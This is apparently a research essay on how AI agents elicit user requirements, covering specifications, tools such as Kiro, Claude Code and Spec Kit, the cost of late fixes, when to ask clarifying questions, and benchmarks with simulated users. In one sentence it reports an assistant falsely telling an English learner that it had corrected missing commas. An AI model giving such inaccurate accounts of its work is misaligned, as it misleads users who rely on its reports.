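At seven seconds a question, the photo agent would keep asking until it knew what the user wanted. Its limit would then be the user's patience, which depends on the quality of the questions as well as their number. *Simulating and Modeling the Risk of Conversational Search* (2022) models patience with two limits, one on all questions and one on bad questions. These limits are assumptions for a simulation, but they fit the reasons people gave for stopping and what some of CARE's users said. Four of the 22 people who tried CARE felt that it sometimes asked too many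 questions, and one complained about questions on things they didn't care about.

### From answers to a specification

A transcript of the interview is a poor specification. It mixes firm decisions with passing thoughts, and a later answer may contradict an earlier one. Suppose the person writing the retirement toast gave these answers:

- The host allows five minutes and will cut off anyone who runs over.
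- The toast should be funny, maybe with some golf jokes.
- They haven't decided whether to mention the difficult year.
- They want to tell three stories, each about three minutes long.
- They want to leave the friend's family out of it.
- They want to thank the friend's wife for putting up with the late nights.

A bad specification might read: "Write a funny five-minute toast with plenty of golf jokes for an audience of colleagues. Tell all three stories, touch tactfully on the difficult year and thank the friend's wife." The user might well approve it because it sounds reasonable. But it turns a passing thought about golf into a requirement, settles a decision the user had put off, omits one of two contradictory answers, requires nine minutes of stories in a five-minute toast and specifies an audience the user never mentioned.

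A better specification keeps these problems visible:

| Kind of entry | What it records | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Firm requirement | Five minutes at most, because the host will cut speakers off | Keeps to the limit |
| Weak preferences | A funny tone, with golf jokes if they fit | Gives them up if something more important needs the time |
| Open point | Whether to mention the difficult year | Writes a separate paragraph that the user can keep or cut |
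| Contradiction | Leave the family out, but thank the friend's wife | Asks what the user meant |
| Requests that can't be met together | Three long stories in five minutes | Asks whether to shorten them or choose one |
| Assumption | The guests are mostly colleagues | Shows it to the user for correction |

The contradiction may be a misunderstanding. Perhaps the user only meant that the toast shouldn't make jokes about the family. The stories are a different problem, because the user meant everything they said and there isn't time for it all. The system has to ask what the user would give up, since asking "Which did you mean?" wouldn't help.

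Recording the reason for a requirement also helps, because if the host later offers ten minutes, anyone reading the specification can see that the limit no longer applies. Separating weak preferences from firm requirements helps prevent over-specification, which spoiled some of the social media feeds.

The open point can wait because a paragraph is easy to cut, but an agent booking travel would have to settle the dates before paying.

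### Checking for conflicts

Conflicts are harder to spot in a long specification. *Requirements analysis* describes how Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon Web Services, looks for them. A language model translates each requirement into formal logic several times. If the translations fall into a few groups with different meanings, the wording is probably ambiguous, and Kiro asks the developer to choose between the top two. For example, "remove the record" could mean erasing it, or hiding it from users but keeping it for audits.

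A program called a solver then checks whether the requirements, written as logical statements, can all be true at once. In Kiro's example, an order system must fulfill any submitted order that is in stock and must never fulfill an order that has been canceled and refunded. Each rule seems sensible alone, but they conflict when a customer resubmits such an order. The solver can also find situations that no rule covers.

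The solver can raise false alarms, as Kiro acknowledges, because people leave out background facts that everyone in their field knows. If customers can't resubmit canceled orders, the conflict in the example will never arise, and a question about it wastes the developer's time.

The tool also adds requirements. Before the logical analysis, a language model rewrites vague requirements and fills gaps. In an example about deleting a property from a rental platform, it turns five rules into eight. One new rule blocks the deletion if the property has active leases, which the developer never mentioned in the original request. The developer would probably want this rule, but it is still an assumption. Kiro labels the new rules "added" in its explanation, and a specification should keep these labels so that the developer can tell which rules they asked for.

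Kiro's *Analyze Requirements* says developers can dismiss a question when the ambiguity is deliberate. The specification should then record the ambiguity as an open point, so that the agent doesn't later treat its own guess as the developer's decision.

### Getting the user to check it

*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) describes this last stage as part of "specification alignment". The user states the outcome they want, or the system infers it. The user then checks the system's interpretation against their own and refines it until the two match closely enough. If someone types "Write a TODO app", for example, the assistant might reply that it will write one in JavaScript and HTML that lets users add and delete items. A user who wanted a phone app can object before the assistant writes any code.

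Specification alignment concerns only what the system should produce. Terry and colleagues treat control over how the system does the work and help with checking the result as separate problems. An image generator might include everything the user asked for and still produce an ugly picture.

They also note that an assistant can act before the user confirms and then explain how it understood the request, which is efficient if the result is as easy to edit as the specification. But they want the user to confirm in advance if an action is costly, unsafe or impossible to undo. The assistant may also have to correct the user's expectations, for example by saying that it can't write code in a particular programming language. The paper applies these ideas to existing tools and doesn't test whether users who confirm a specification get better results.

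CARE keeps the specification on screen throughout the conversation, in a "Needs Panel" beside the chat that lists what the user has said they want. The user can edit, add or delete entries, and the finished plan labels its parts with the needs they address. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, 22 people, mostly master's students, used both CARE and an ordinary chatbot based on the same model, GPT-4o. Sixteen preferred CARE. Participants found that it made complex tasks easier to organize and gave them more new ideas, but their ratings of how well the answers matched their personal needs did not differ significantly between the two systems (p = 0.082).

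Seven participants said the labels reassured them that the system had used their input. However, CARE also asked more questions than the chatbot and displayed its plans differently, so the study can't show that participants preferred it because of the panel. The researchers did not report how often people corrected mistakes in their recorded needs, which would be the best evidence that they were checking the record.

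*OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested a display that also judges whether each goal has been met. OnGoal infers goals from the user's messages and merges them with earlier ones, replacing a goal if a newer one contradicts it. It then marks whether the chatbot's latest response confirms, contradicts or ignores each goal. Merging is convenient when a user has changed their mind, but in the toast interview it might, without asking, delete the request to leave the family out. OnGoal shows such changes in a timeline and lets users restore the old goal, but they have to notice the change first.

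Twenty people used a chatbot to write an article for two imaginary bosses with conflicting demands, such as formal and informal language. Half had OnGoal's full display and half had a simple list of the goals. People with the full display said reviewing the conversation took less effort (2.0 against 3.2 out of 5) and were more likely to think the chatbot had met a goal (4.5 against 4.1 out of 5). But by OnGoal's own measure, their articles met no more of the six goals (3.7 against 3.8).

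The display may have led people to think the articles were better than they were. Participants who could see its verdicts tended to agree with them and felt more confident when they did, even though they rated the verdicts' accuracy only 2.9 out of 5. Some changed their minds after reading OnGoal's explanation, possibly because they noticed something they had missed, or because they deferred to it. With ten people in each group, the study is too small to show which was more common. Coscia and colleagues also loaded the goals in advance and locked them, so participants couldn't correct a badly recorded goal.

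An approval is therefore weak evidence that a specification is right. Zheng and colleagues found that answering questions may even make users less careful. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to Claude Code, warns that by the tenth request for permission "you're just clicking through". The guide gives no data and is describing approvals of individual commands, but a ten-page specification could easily have the same effect.

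A system can make approval more meaningful by asking about specific consequences. For the toast, it could ask, "This version doesn't mention the family at all. Is that right?" Kiro generates similar questions by looking for situations that the requirements allow or forbid in surprising ways. It can also let a language model answer its questions on the developer's behalf, which saves time but doesn't confirm what the developer wants.

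### Coding tools that write a specification first

Several programming tools already follow this sequence. For larger features, Anthropic suggests that developers start with a short description and ask Claude Code to interview them about technical details, the interface, unusual cases and trade-offs. Claude then writes a specification, and the developer starts a new session to carry it out. The new session doesn't contain the long conversation, which could distract the model, so the specification has to make sense by itself. Anthropic recommends that it name the files involved, state what is out of scope and end with a test that shows the feature works.

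Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which it reads files and proposes a plan without changing anything. Developers can edit the plan before approving it. Anthropic advises developers to skip the plan for small jobs, including any change they can describe in one sentence.

In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), staff member Thariq Shihipar asks Claude for one question at a time, starting with those whose answers would change the structure of the software. He wants the plan to begin with the decisions the developer is most likely to change and end with routine work. This order makes good use of a reader's limited attention, but it depends on Claude knowing which decisions are controversial. Shihipar also has Claude record any departures from the plan and, after the work is done, write a quiz about the changes. He merges the changes only if he gets every answer right.

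Spec Kit produces a separate document at each of four stages: specification, plan, tasks and implementation. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) describes the specification as a living document that developers return to when something doesn't make sense. Before the plan stage, a clarifying command asks one question at a time and updates the specification after each answer. It also keeps a dated list of the questions and answers, so a developer can check where a requirement came from.

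Most of the command's questions come with a recommended answer, which the user can accept by typing "yes". Mintlify advises users to accept these recommendations unless they have specific constraints. That is reasonable for a technical default the user doesn't care about. But people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests, and an accepted suggestion goes on the list as the user's answer. Marking the answers that began as recommendations would make them easier to reconsider.

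Kiro turns a request into requirements, then a design and a list of tasks. Kiro's *Feature Specs* gives a standard format for requirements, in which each one states how the system shall respond when a particular event happens. This makes requirements easier to test, but the format has no obvious place for a weak preference or an undecided point. In a faster version called Quick Spec, developers answer questions at the start and go straight to the task list without approving the requirements or the design. Kiro recommends its conflict check especially for these projects, because nobody has reviewed the requirements.

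The makers' documents explain these features in detail but report no experiments on whether they lead to better software or less rework. Anthropic says that time spent making a specification precise "pays off more than time spent watching the implementation", and Kiro says its own evaluation found language models quite good at refining individual requirements and translating them into logic. Neither company gives figures for these claims. Kiro also cites research in which unclear prompts lowered the success rate of coding models by 20% to 40%. That is a good reason to want clearer requirements, but the research did not test Kiro's analysis. Spec Kit has more than 106,000 stars on GitHub, which shows that developers are interested in it but not how much rework it saves them.

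## What early questions save, and when to ask again

The companies that make these coding tools assume that a clear specification prevents rework. Software engineers have believed this for decades, largely because of figures Barry Boehm collected in the 1970s on the cost of fixing errors.

### The rising cost of fixing errors

Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, plotted the cost of fixing an error against the stage at which developers found it. In data from his employer TRW and from IBM, GTE and Bell Labs, the cost rose steeply at later stages. Changing one sentence of a specification is easy until the design, the code, the tests and the training material all depend on it.

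In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is often 100 times as expensive as fixing it during the requirements and design phase. For small systems where a failure does little harm, they put the ratio closer to 5 to 1.

How much longer a late fix takes strongly affects which questions are worth asking. Suppose a question takes as long to answer as the misunderstanding would take to fix early on. If a late fix takes 100 times as long, the question is worth asking whenever it has more than a 1% chance of preventing the mistake. If it takes only 5 times as long, the chance has to be more than 20%, and many questions won't meet that threshold.

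Critics have found that the evidence for the steep curve is thin. According to TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013), Laurent Bossavit concluded that Boehm had misrepresented the few studies he cited, one of which found a 2 to 1 ratio in the opposite direction. Many articles copy a similar chart from the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", but the newsletter Computer Things reports that Bossavit searched for the study behind it and found that there wasn't one.

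Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, also traced the citations. One paper listed nine sources for the claim that errors cost more to fix later, but only Boehm's 1981 book used real project data, and several of the others were made-up examples. Menzies and colleagues found other real evidence, but it was mixed. A report on five NASA projects matched Boehm's curve, while at another NASA center, some minor errors took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. The raw data behind most of these reports are no longer available.

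### What later projects showed

Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their working time in minutes, along with the stages at which each error arose and was fixed. To estimate the time per error, the researchers divided the time spent on a review or test by the number of errors fixed in it.

The table compares their results for requirements errors with the ratios that later writers took from Boehm's book.

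| Stage of the fix | Relative cost, from Boehm's book | Median time in the later projects |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 | 12–13 minutes |
| Design | 5 | 9–10 minutes |
| Code | 10 | 13 minutes |
| Testing | 50 | 10–33 minutes |

The 33-minute figure is for integration testing, when developers combine their code with other people's. That is about two and a half times as long as in the requirements review, but fix times varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. The slowest tenth of requirements errors took more than 42 minutes to fix in the requirements review and more than 126 minutes in system testing. The only statistically significant increase was for planning errors, which took 8 minutes to fix in the requirements review and 24 minutes in tests of individual units of code.

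These results rule out a 50-fold increase in fix time for projects like these, but not a smaller one. Menzies and colleagues were looking for fixes that take longer than fixes at all the earlier stages combined. An increase from 13 minutes to 33 wouldn't meet that standard, but someone with hundreds of errors to fix would notice it.

The projects were also unusual in that they all used the Team Software Process, which has frequent reviews, and their developers fixed 44% of errors before writing any code. Most of the projects were small, and the data stop at delivery, whereas Boehm and Basili's 100 to 1 ratio is for problems fixed after delivery. Menzies and colleagues suggest that modern tools and methods may have reduced the extra effort of fixing problems late, but that the older pattern may still hold for very large systems.

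The developers' definition of an error is a bigger problem for applying these results to elicitation interviews. They counted any change needed to make the product correct, and about a quarter of the fixes were to comments and other documentation. A team that correctly builds something the customer doesn't want might log very few errors.

The older belief has lasted anyway. A reviewer of the study checked four undergraduate textbooks and found that all of them still taught the steep increase (It Will Never Work in Theory, *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, 2021).

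### Needs that appear only in a result

Boehm did not think a team could settle everything in advance. In *Software Engineering*, Boehm (1979) cited IBM data in which an average project's requirements changed by 25% during development. An interview can prevent only avoidable rework. Boehm and Basili later estimated that such rework took up 40% to 50% of projects' effort, but they thought some rework was unavoidable because people discover requirements by trying out prototypes.

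Donald Schön called this kind of discovery reflection-in-action in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), his study of how professionals think. In one of his cases, a student named Petra, designing a school for a sloping site, draws six classrooms, sees that they are too small in scale to do much with, and regroups them into larger L shapes. An interviewer could not have learned this requirement from her beforehand, because she noticed the problem only after drawing the classrooms.

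The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made a related argument in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). A canoeist may plan a route through rapids, but once in the water they respond to the currents. The plan still helps them start from a good position. Suchman also watched people use a photocopier whose help system was designed on the assumption that they were following a particular plan. The system could detect only a few of their actions, so when someone misunderstood a step, it could keep giving instructions for a situation they weren't in. An agent that follows an approved specification too rigidly can fail in the same way.

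Schön and Suchman described individual cases closely but did not measure how much early planning saves. An interview could still establish a lot in cases like theirs. Schön's architecture student, Petra, knew before she drew anything that the building was a school and the site was on a slope, and being wrong about either would have wasted a lot of her work.

### Drafting first

AI has made it much faster to find out what people want by showing them something. A model can write a retirement toast in seconds, so most of the time now goes to the user reading the draft, working out what is wrong with it and explaining that to the model.

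If a user takes 3 minutes to read and correct a draft of a toast, a 6-minute interview has to save two rounds of revision to be worthwhile, which is a lot for such a short text. If a research report takes 30 minutes to read and correct, a 6-minute interview before each report needs to save only one round in every five reports.

Revising a draft can also be frustrating. In *Conversations in Space*, Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026) spoke to eight people who used chatbots heavily at work. Six disliked having to choose between accepting a result and regenerating all of it, and seven edited the text themselves instead of asking for changes. One was "scared to ask for changes because it might ruin what is already working". Another said it took about five minutes to copy everything into a new chat whenever they wanted to try a different approach.

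Amin and colleagues built a tool that lets users branch a conversation and keep both versions, which should make it easier to explore with drafts. They tested it with 24 people over five days but did not compare it with asking questions first.

Boehm also objected to building something quickly and adjusting it later because people who use a system develop ways of working around its faults, and these habits are hard to change. This is a reason to ask more questions before building a booking system that a salon will use every day, but it hardly matters for a toast.

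Boehm, Terence Gray and Thomas Seewaldt compared specifying with prototyping in an experiment they published in 1984. Seven teams built the same small program, four starting with a specification and three with a prototype. The prototyping teams used about 45% less effort, and their programs were easier to learn and use. The specification teams' programs were somewhat more robust and had more coherent designs. Boehm concluded that a mixture was better than either approach alone. With only seven teams, differences in skill could explain some of the results, but few researchers can afford to have many teams build the same software.

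Among recent experiments with AI, the one by Zheng and colleagues comes closest to this comparison, because half the participants got a response at once. Participants who first answered questions requested fewer changes afterward, but they also checked the responses less, so they may have missed some changes they needed.

We still don't know whether an interview or a quick draft gets people to a result they are happy with sooner, or for which tasks. Popowski and colleagues did not count revisions to the feeds, and Kim and colleagues reported shorter conversations, but with simulated users.

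### What an answer is worth later in a task

An agent can also start work and ask its questions along the way. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much an answer helps at different points in a long task. They used 84 versions of tasks from which other researchers had removed one or more of four kinds of information:

- the goal, such as the format of the result
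- the input, such as which folder contains the data
- a constraint, such as the period to cover
- the context, meaning background knowledge about the subject

The tasks came from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas has short tasks that require software tools, TheAgentCompany has office work at a simulated company, and SWE-Bench Pro has code repairs. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted tasks from all three benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only those from MCP-Atlas.

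The researchers first gave each model the complete instructions and counted how many actions it needed. They then gave it incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number of actions, in a user message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The models could not ask for the information themselves. For comparison, the researchers also ran each task without ever supplying it.

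Each model attempted each version three times. The table shows how often at least one attempt succeeded, so the success rate for a single attempt would be lower.

| Task and missing information | Complete from the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Tools: input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
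| Code: goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Code: input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Code: constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

In the tool tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through was almost as good as knowing it from the start. Most of the benefit was gone by the 30% point, and all of it by 70%. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point came after the first or second action and the 30% point no later than the sixth.

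Gulati and colleagues explain this with a simple model of how an agent becomes committed to a guess:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

V(t) is the value of getting the information at point t, and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to then that depended on it. In the tool tasks, knowing the goal from the start raised the success rate by 40 percentage points, while learning it 30% of the way through raised it by 10. Under the formula, a 10-point gain implies that at most three quarters of the agent's actions up to then depended on the goal.

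The formula assumes that the agent can't undo those actions. This is often wrong for code, because an agent can rewrite it, which may explain why late answers still helped with code repairs. Agents that learned the goal at the 90% point succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it.

In their abstract, Gulati and colleagues make the stronger claim that asking for any kind of clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. This was not true of the code repairs, where late information about the goal, the input or a constraint was always better than none. In the tool tasks, learning the input at the 90% point did look harmful (25% against 33%), but the difference is about two cases in 28.

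They also say that information about the input keeps its value until about halfway through a task. In the tool tasks, though, supplying it at the 30% or 50% point raised the success rate by only 3 percentage points, compared with 24 when it was known from the start. The larger drop for goals is also based on few cases, with 14 successes out of 18 at the 10% point and 9 at the 30% point.

The other results provide little evidence about timing. Even with complete instructions, the agents succeeded in at most 29% of the office cases, so an answer could not help much. In the tool tasks, supplying a missing constraint from the start made no difference, and there were too few tasks with missing context to draw conclusions. The best-supported result is that, on tasks the agent would probably fail without the information, learning the goal or a constraint by the 30% point was significantly better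 than never learning it. The researchers found no significant benefit from learning it later.

One tool task asked for data in a format suitable for spreadsheets, and without more detail the models produced JSON, a format meant mainly for programs. When the researchers specified CSV 10% of the way through the task, the models used it from the start. At 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. By 90%, all three had finished in the wrong format. Converting JSON to CSV is usually easy, so the late failures may have happened less because the change was hard than because the models didn't return to finished work.

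Gulati and colleagues also estimated how much work a late answer wasted, by counting the actions that did not appear when the agent had complete instructions. In the office tasks, the wasted share rose from 0% at the 10% point to 22% at the 90% point. In the code repairs, the average number of wasted actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4. These are upper estimates, because an agent that looks through a database for the right table may learn something useful on the way.

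### When the models asked

In a separate test, the researchers let three of the models ask questions during office tasks, in 100 sessions per model. A simulated user replied with exactly the missing information.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

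The models' instructions warned that the task might be missing critical information and told them to ask for it, which is more encouragement than most users would give. Gemini 3 Flash still never asked. All three models are now out of date, and newer ones may behave differently.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that the models asked about goals much too late. But the questions they measured came from office tasks, where the timing of an answer about the goal made no clear difference. The evidence for asking within the first 10% comes from the much shorter tool tasks. An agent may also have good reason to read some files first, since it might find the answer there or think of a better question.

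Asking more often was not associated with better results. GPT-5.2 asked up to five questions in a session and completed 3% of its sessions successfully, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never asked more than one and completed 11%. The models also differ in many other ways.

The information was also always correct and available. A person who hasn't decided what they want can't supply it at the 10% point, but they may be able to decide at the 50% point, when there is something to look at.

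### What to settle first and what to leave open

A sensible division depends on how much later work rests on a decision and how easily someone can reverse it. Suppose an agent is preparing a quarterly sales report for a company's board:

| When to settle it | Kind of decision | In the sales report |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting | Most of the work depends on it, or the agent can't undo a mistake | Fiscal or calendar quarters; whether the agent may email the board |
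| In a draft | The user can judge it quickly and change it easily | Order of the sections, style of the charts, tone |
| When it comes up | Nobody could have known about it at the start | Two databases give different sales totals |

If the user can't answer an important question at the start, the agent should make the smallest draft that would help them decide, before it does much work that depends on the answer. For example, before building a whole report, it could show one region's figures by fiscal quarter and by calendar quarter, which the user can read in a few seconds.

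The rule for when to ask still applies after the work has started, but the numbers change. Suppose a wrong choice of quarter would waste 30 minutes of the user's time, a question takes 2 minutes, and users give the wrong answer 5% of the time. At first, the agent's guess has an estimated 10% chance of being wrong. Going ahead would lose the user 3 minutes on average and asking would lose 3.5, so the agent shouldn't ask.

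The agent then opens last year's report and finds that it used the other kind of quarter. If the chance of a mistake is now 50%, going ahead loses 15 minutes on average, while asking still loses only 3.5. The agent should stop and ask, even though it was right not to ask earlier.

The agent should also ask again if it finds that the job will cost much more than the user expected, or that it can't meet two of the requirements together. It should check before doing anything the user hasn't authorized and can't reverse, such as sending the report to the board. If the user is about to leave it running overnight, it should ask sooner, because a question it reaches at midnight will hold up the work until morning.

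A user's corrections can show that something is missing from the specification. If the user asks for a shorter version of a board report and then says it leaves out too much, a third draft could easily be wrong too. The agent should ask what the board will use the report for and add the answer to the specification before writing another draft.

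## Testing whether an interview worked

If nobody asks for changes to the board report, the agent may have got it right, or the board may not have read it closely. Other signs of success are just as ambiguous, so a good test of an interview needs several.

### What to measure

The most direct measure is how often the system's choices match the judgments the user makes later. But if a user dislikes nine articles out of ten, a system that rejects everything will agree with them 90% of the time. Researchers therefore need to compare the system's score with its score without an interview, as Li and colleagues did in the GATE experiment. Agreement can also rise because the interview changed the user's mind.

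Researchers can instead show the user two results, one made with the interview and one without, and ask which is better. Even if the results are shown in random order, users who recognize the one from their interview may favor it because they put more work into it. Interviews can also make people rate more strictly, as in the feed experiment, so it's risky to compare their ratings with those of people who weren't interviewed.

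The length of an interview can understate the user's effort, because a short interview may leave them with an hour of corrections. A better measure is the user's total time from the first request to a result they accept, with waiting time reported separately.

Counting later corrections seems the most direct way to measure rework, but people leave many mistakes uncorrected. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined real chatbot conversations in which the assistant disagreed with something the user had said. Of the users who replied, 24% disputed objections that a language model judged mistaken, and 19% disputed objections it judged correct. A second model's judgments on part of the data gave a wider gap, 27% against 14%, but most users still didn't dispute the mistakes. In a conversation described in *MIMESIS* (2026), an assistant falsely told an English learner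 that it had corrected some missing commas, and the learner accepted the explanation and carried on chatting.

An interview could reduce corrections by making people check results less carefully. Suppose an interview and a quick draft both lead to 30 mistakes in every 100 results. If interviewed users notice and correct half of their mistakes and the others 80%, the interviewed users will make 15 corrections and the others 24, even though the interview prevented no mistakes.

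Asking people weeks later whether they are satisfied catches problems that take time to appear. But if 60 of 100 people have stopped using the result by then, a survey of the remaining 40 may find that nearly everyone is happy. Researchers also need to contact the people who stopped and ask whether the result was wrong from the start or their wishes changed.

### Benchmarks that reward asking

Benchmarks avoid some of these problems by fixing the right answer in advance, though people may not agree with it. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers of an airline or a shop in conversations with an AI agent. The agent passed an automatic check if it left the company's database in the expected state. The participants thought that 70.6% of the failed conversations had succeeded, and that 33% of the passed ones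 had failed or only partly succeeded. Later audits found problems with the benchmark's tasks and scoring, which may explain some of this disagreement.

*Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced IN3, an early benchmark for interviewing. Its test set has 108 tasks, 95 of them vague. "Locate the best yoga class in my city", for example, doesn't name the city or explain what "best" means. Annotators worked from GPT-4's suggestions to list the missing details and grade their importance. A system does well if it recognizes which tasks are vague, asks about the listed details and includes the user's answers in a summary.

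The researchers' own small model, Mistral-Interact, correctly judged whether a task was vague 85% of the time. A system that called every task vague would have been right 88% of the time. Mistral-Interact also recovered 72% of the most important details, but a detail counted as recovered once the model asked about it, whatever the user replied. The users were eight people who imagined having each task and could answer however they liked, so they could always make up a preference. The scores don't distinguish invented preferences from real ones.

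Qian and colleagues also had an agent carry out ten of the tasks with and without the interview. The share of unnecessary subtasks in its plans was 22% without the interview and 2% with it. However, the person who had been interviewed judged both plans against the goal written after the interview. For example, one user had asked for a study plan for law school exams, and the interview narrowed this to criminal law. The plan made without an interview looked too general because it covered every subject, although that was a sensible reading of the original request.

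Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested six kinds of behavior that they think help people stay in control of their lives. One of them is asking clarifying questions. Each of its 500 invented requests leaves out something obvious, as when a traveler with $100 a day asks where to find authentic local food but doesn't name the city. The model's response starts with 10 points and loses:

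- all 10 if it asks nothing
- 4 if its questions miss the most important gap
- 3 if its questions are unclear
- 2 if it doesn't explain why it needs the information

The average score across 25 models was 24%, but four of the newest models at the time scored between 62% and 81%. Every request in the test lacks crucial information and models lose no points for extra questions, so a model that always asked could do very well. The test also ends after one response, so nobody answers the model's questions and there is no result to judge. The instructions for writing the requests said that the user should already have the missing information. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against trying to maximize the score and note that experienced users may prefer a useful guess.

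### Ask2Decide

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) scored the plan an agent makes after asking questions. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, rostering nurses and blending candy. The agent receives a short request and incomplete records. A person or a language model plays the "operator", who knows a few facts missing from the records.

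In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 must return by 11:40, but today it has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't change the best plan. Tang and colleagues call this second kind of fact a twin. An agent that asks about everything will learn both facts, while one that thinks about its plan should be more likely to ask about vehicle 1.

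To decide which facts matter, the researchers first define the loss of a plan, ℓ. It is 1 if the plan is impossible to carry out. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The value of learning a fact is then:

Δ = min over all plans x of max{ℓ(x) if the fact is false, ℓ(x) if the fact is true}

An agent that doesn't know whether the fact is true can choose the plan whose worse outcome has the smallest loss, and Δ is that loss. If one plan is best either way, Δ is 0 and the agent has no reason to ask. This calculation needs no probabilities, unlike the expected losses in the photo-folder example, but it gives an unlikely possibility as much weight as a likely one.

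The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. Vehicle 1's return time is worth 0.353 to an agent with only the records but 0.007 to one that knows all the other hidden facts. A 25-minute limit on rides is worth nothing by itself but 0.141 once the agent knows the rest. Some facts, such as today's price for glucose syrup in the candy task, lower the profit but aren't useful because they leave the best recipe unchanged.

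Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions, covering 22 of the tasks. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it, often saying only that the plan was wrong. A language model given an ordinary prompt to play the operator omitted the fact in only 7%. This simulated operator made the task look harder at first, but made bad plans look slightly easier to fix. The agent's first plan was impossible to carry out in 49% of sessions with the simulated operator and 33% with people, and its final plan was impossible in 6% and 8%, respectively.

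Tang and colleagues used the human sessions to calibrate a second simulated operator, which omitted the correcting fact 48% of the time. They then used it to test four models on all 43 tasks. The agents could revise a rejected plan up to twice.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan impossible | Useful facts learned before first plan | Twins learned before first plan | Final plan impossible |
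|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% | 58% |

When the same models had every fact from the start, they produced impossible plans on only 5% to 28% of tasks, so most of the failures came from missing information rather than poor planning. The three models that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of the useful facts and 32% to 41% of the twins, which is only slightly better than an agent asking indiscriminately. On 17 larger tasks, even this advantage disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the twins.

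Tang and colleagues score the first plan because scoring only final plans would reward trial and error. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, asked almost no questions but still fixed many of its plans after the operator rejected them.

The operators answer only questions about a specific object, so an agent that asks "Any other constraints?" learns nothing. This stops the agent from getting every fact at once, but it also rules out open questions, which a real dispatcher might answer with the one fact that matters. Agents might therefore learn more from real dispatchers than the benchmark suggests.

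The participants also had the hidden facts in front of them, along with a check on each plan and optional hints about which fact a question concerned, so they always had an answer, even when they withheld it. Ask2Decide is therefore a good test of whether a system can recover details that somebody already knows, but not of whether it can help people decide what they want. COSHOP comes closer because its simulated shoppers can't answer some questions at first, though each still has a fixed target. None of these benchmarks rewards a system for noticing that a user hasn't made up their mind.

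### How simulated users differ from people

Simulated users are usually too helpful. Zhou and colleagues tested 31 simulated users on the same tasks they had given people. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose models playing the customer, up to 77.8%. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% of people's messages, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

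*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones, so researchers can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount. Changing the model that played the user also changed the success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

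Simulated users also supply preferences that nobody gave them. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), 78% of the simulated user's answers to agents' questions added details absent from the task, and 9% contradicted it. Pranav M R and colleagues told their simulated user to say it had no preference when its description didn't include one. This prevents invention but treats undecided users as indifferent. They also told it to give one detail at a time, but in an audit of one trained assistant's conversations, 31% of the simulated user's answers revealed two or more.

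Simulated users also react to mistakes differently from people. A simulated user based on an OpenAI model disputed 49% of the objections that Huang's judge labeled mistaken and 21% of those it labeled correct, a much larger gap than among people. A revision count from such a user would reflect the assistant's errors better than a count from real users.

Simulated users are improving. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, trained one to cover its task while being classified as human by a detector program. It met their standards for both covering the task and sounding natural in 46% of its conversations, compared with 14% for the best earlier simulator. The standard for sounding natural was lenient, since only one of three detectors had to classify it as human. Others have copied people's habits from logs. *JumpStarter* (2024)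 drew on 16 sessions with a planning tool, in which people accepted every overall outline but usually went through several versions of a draft before saving it.

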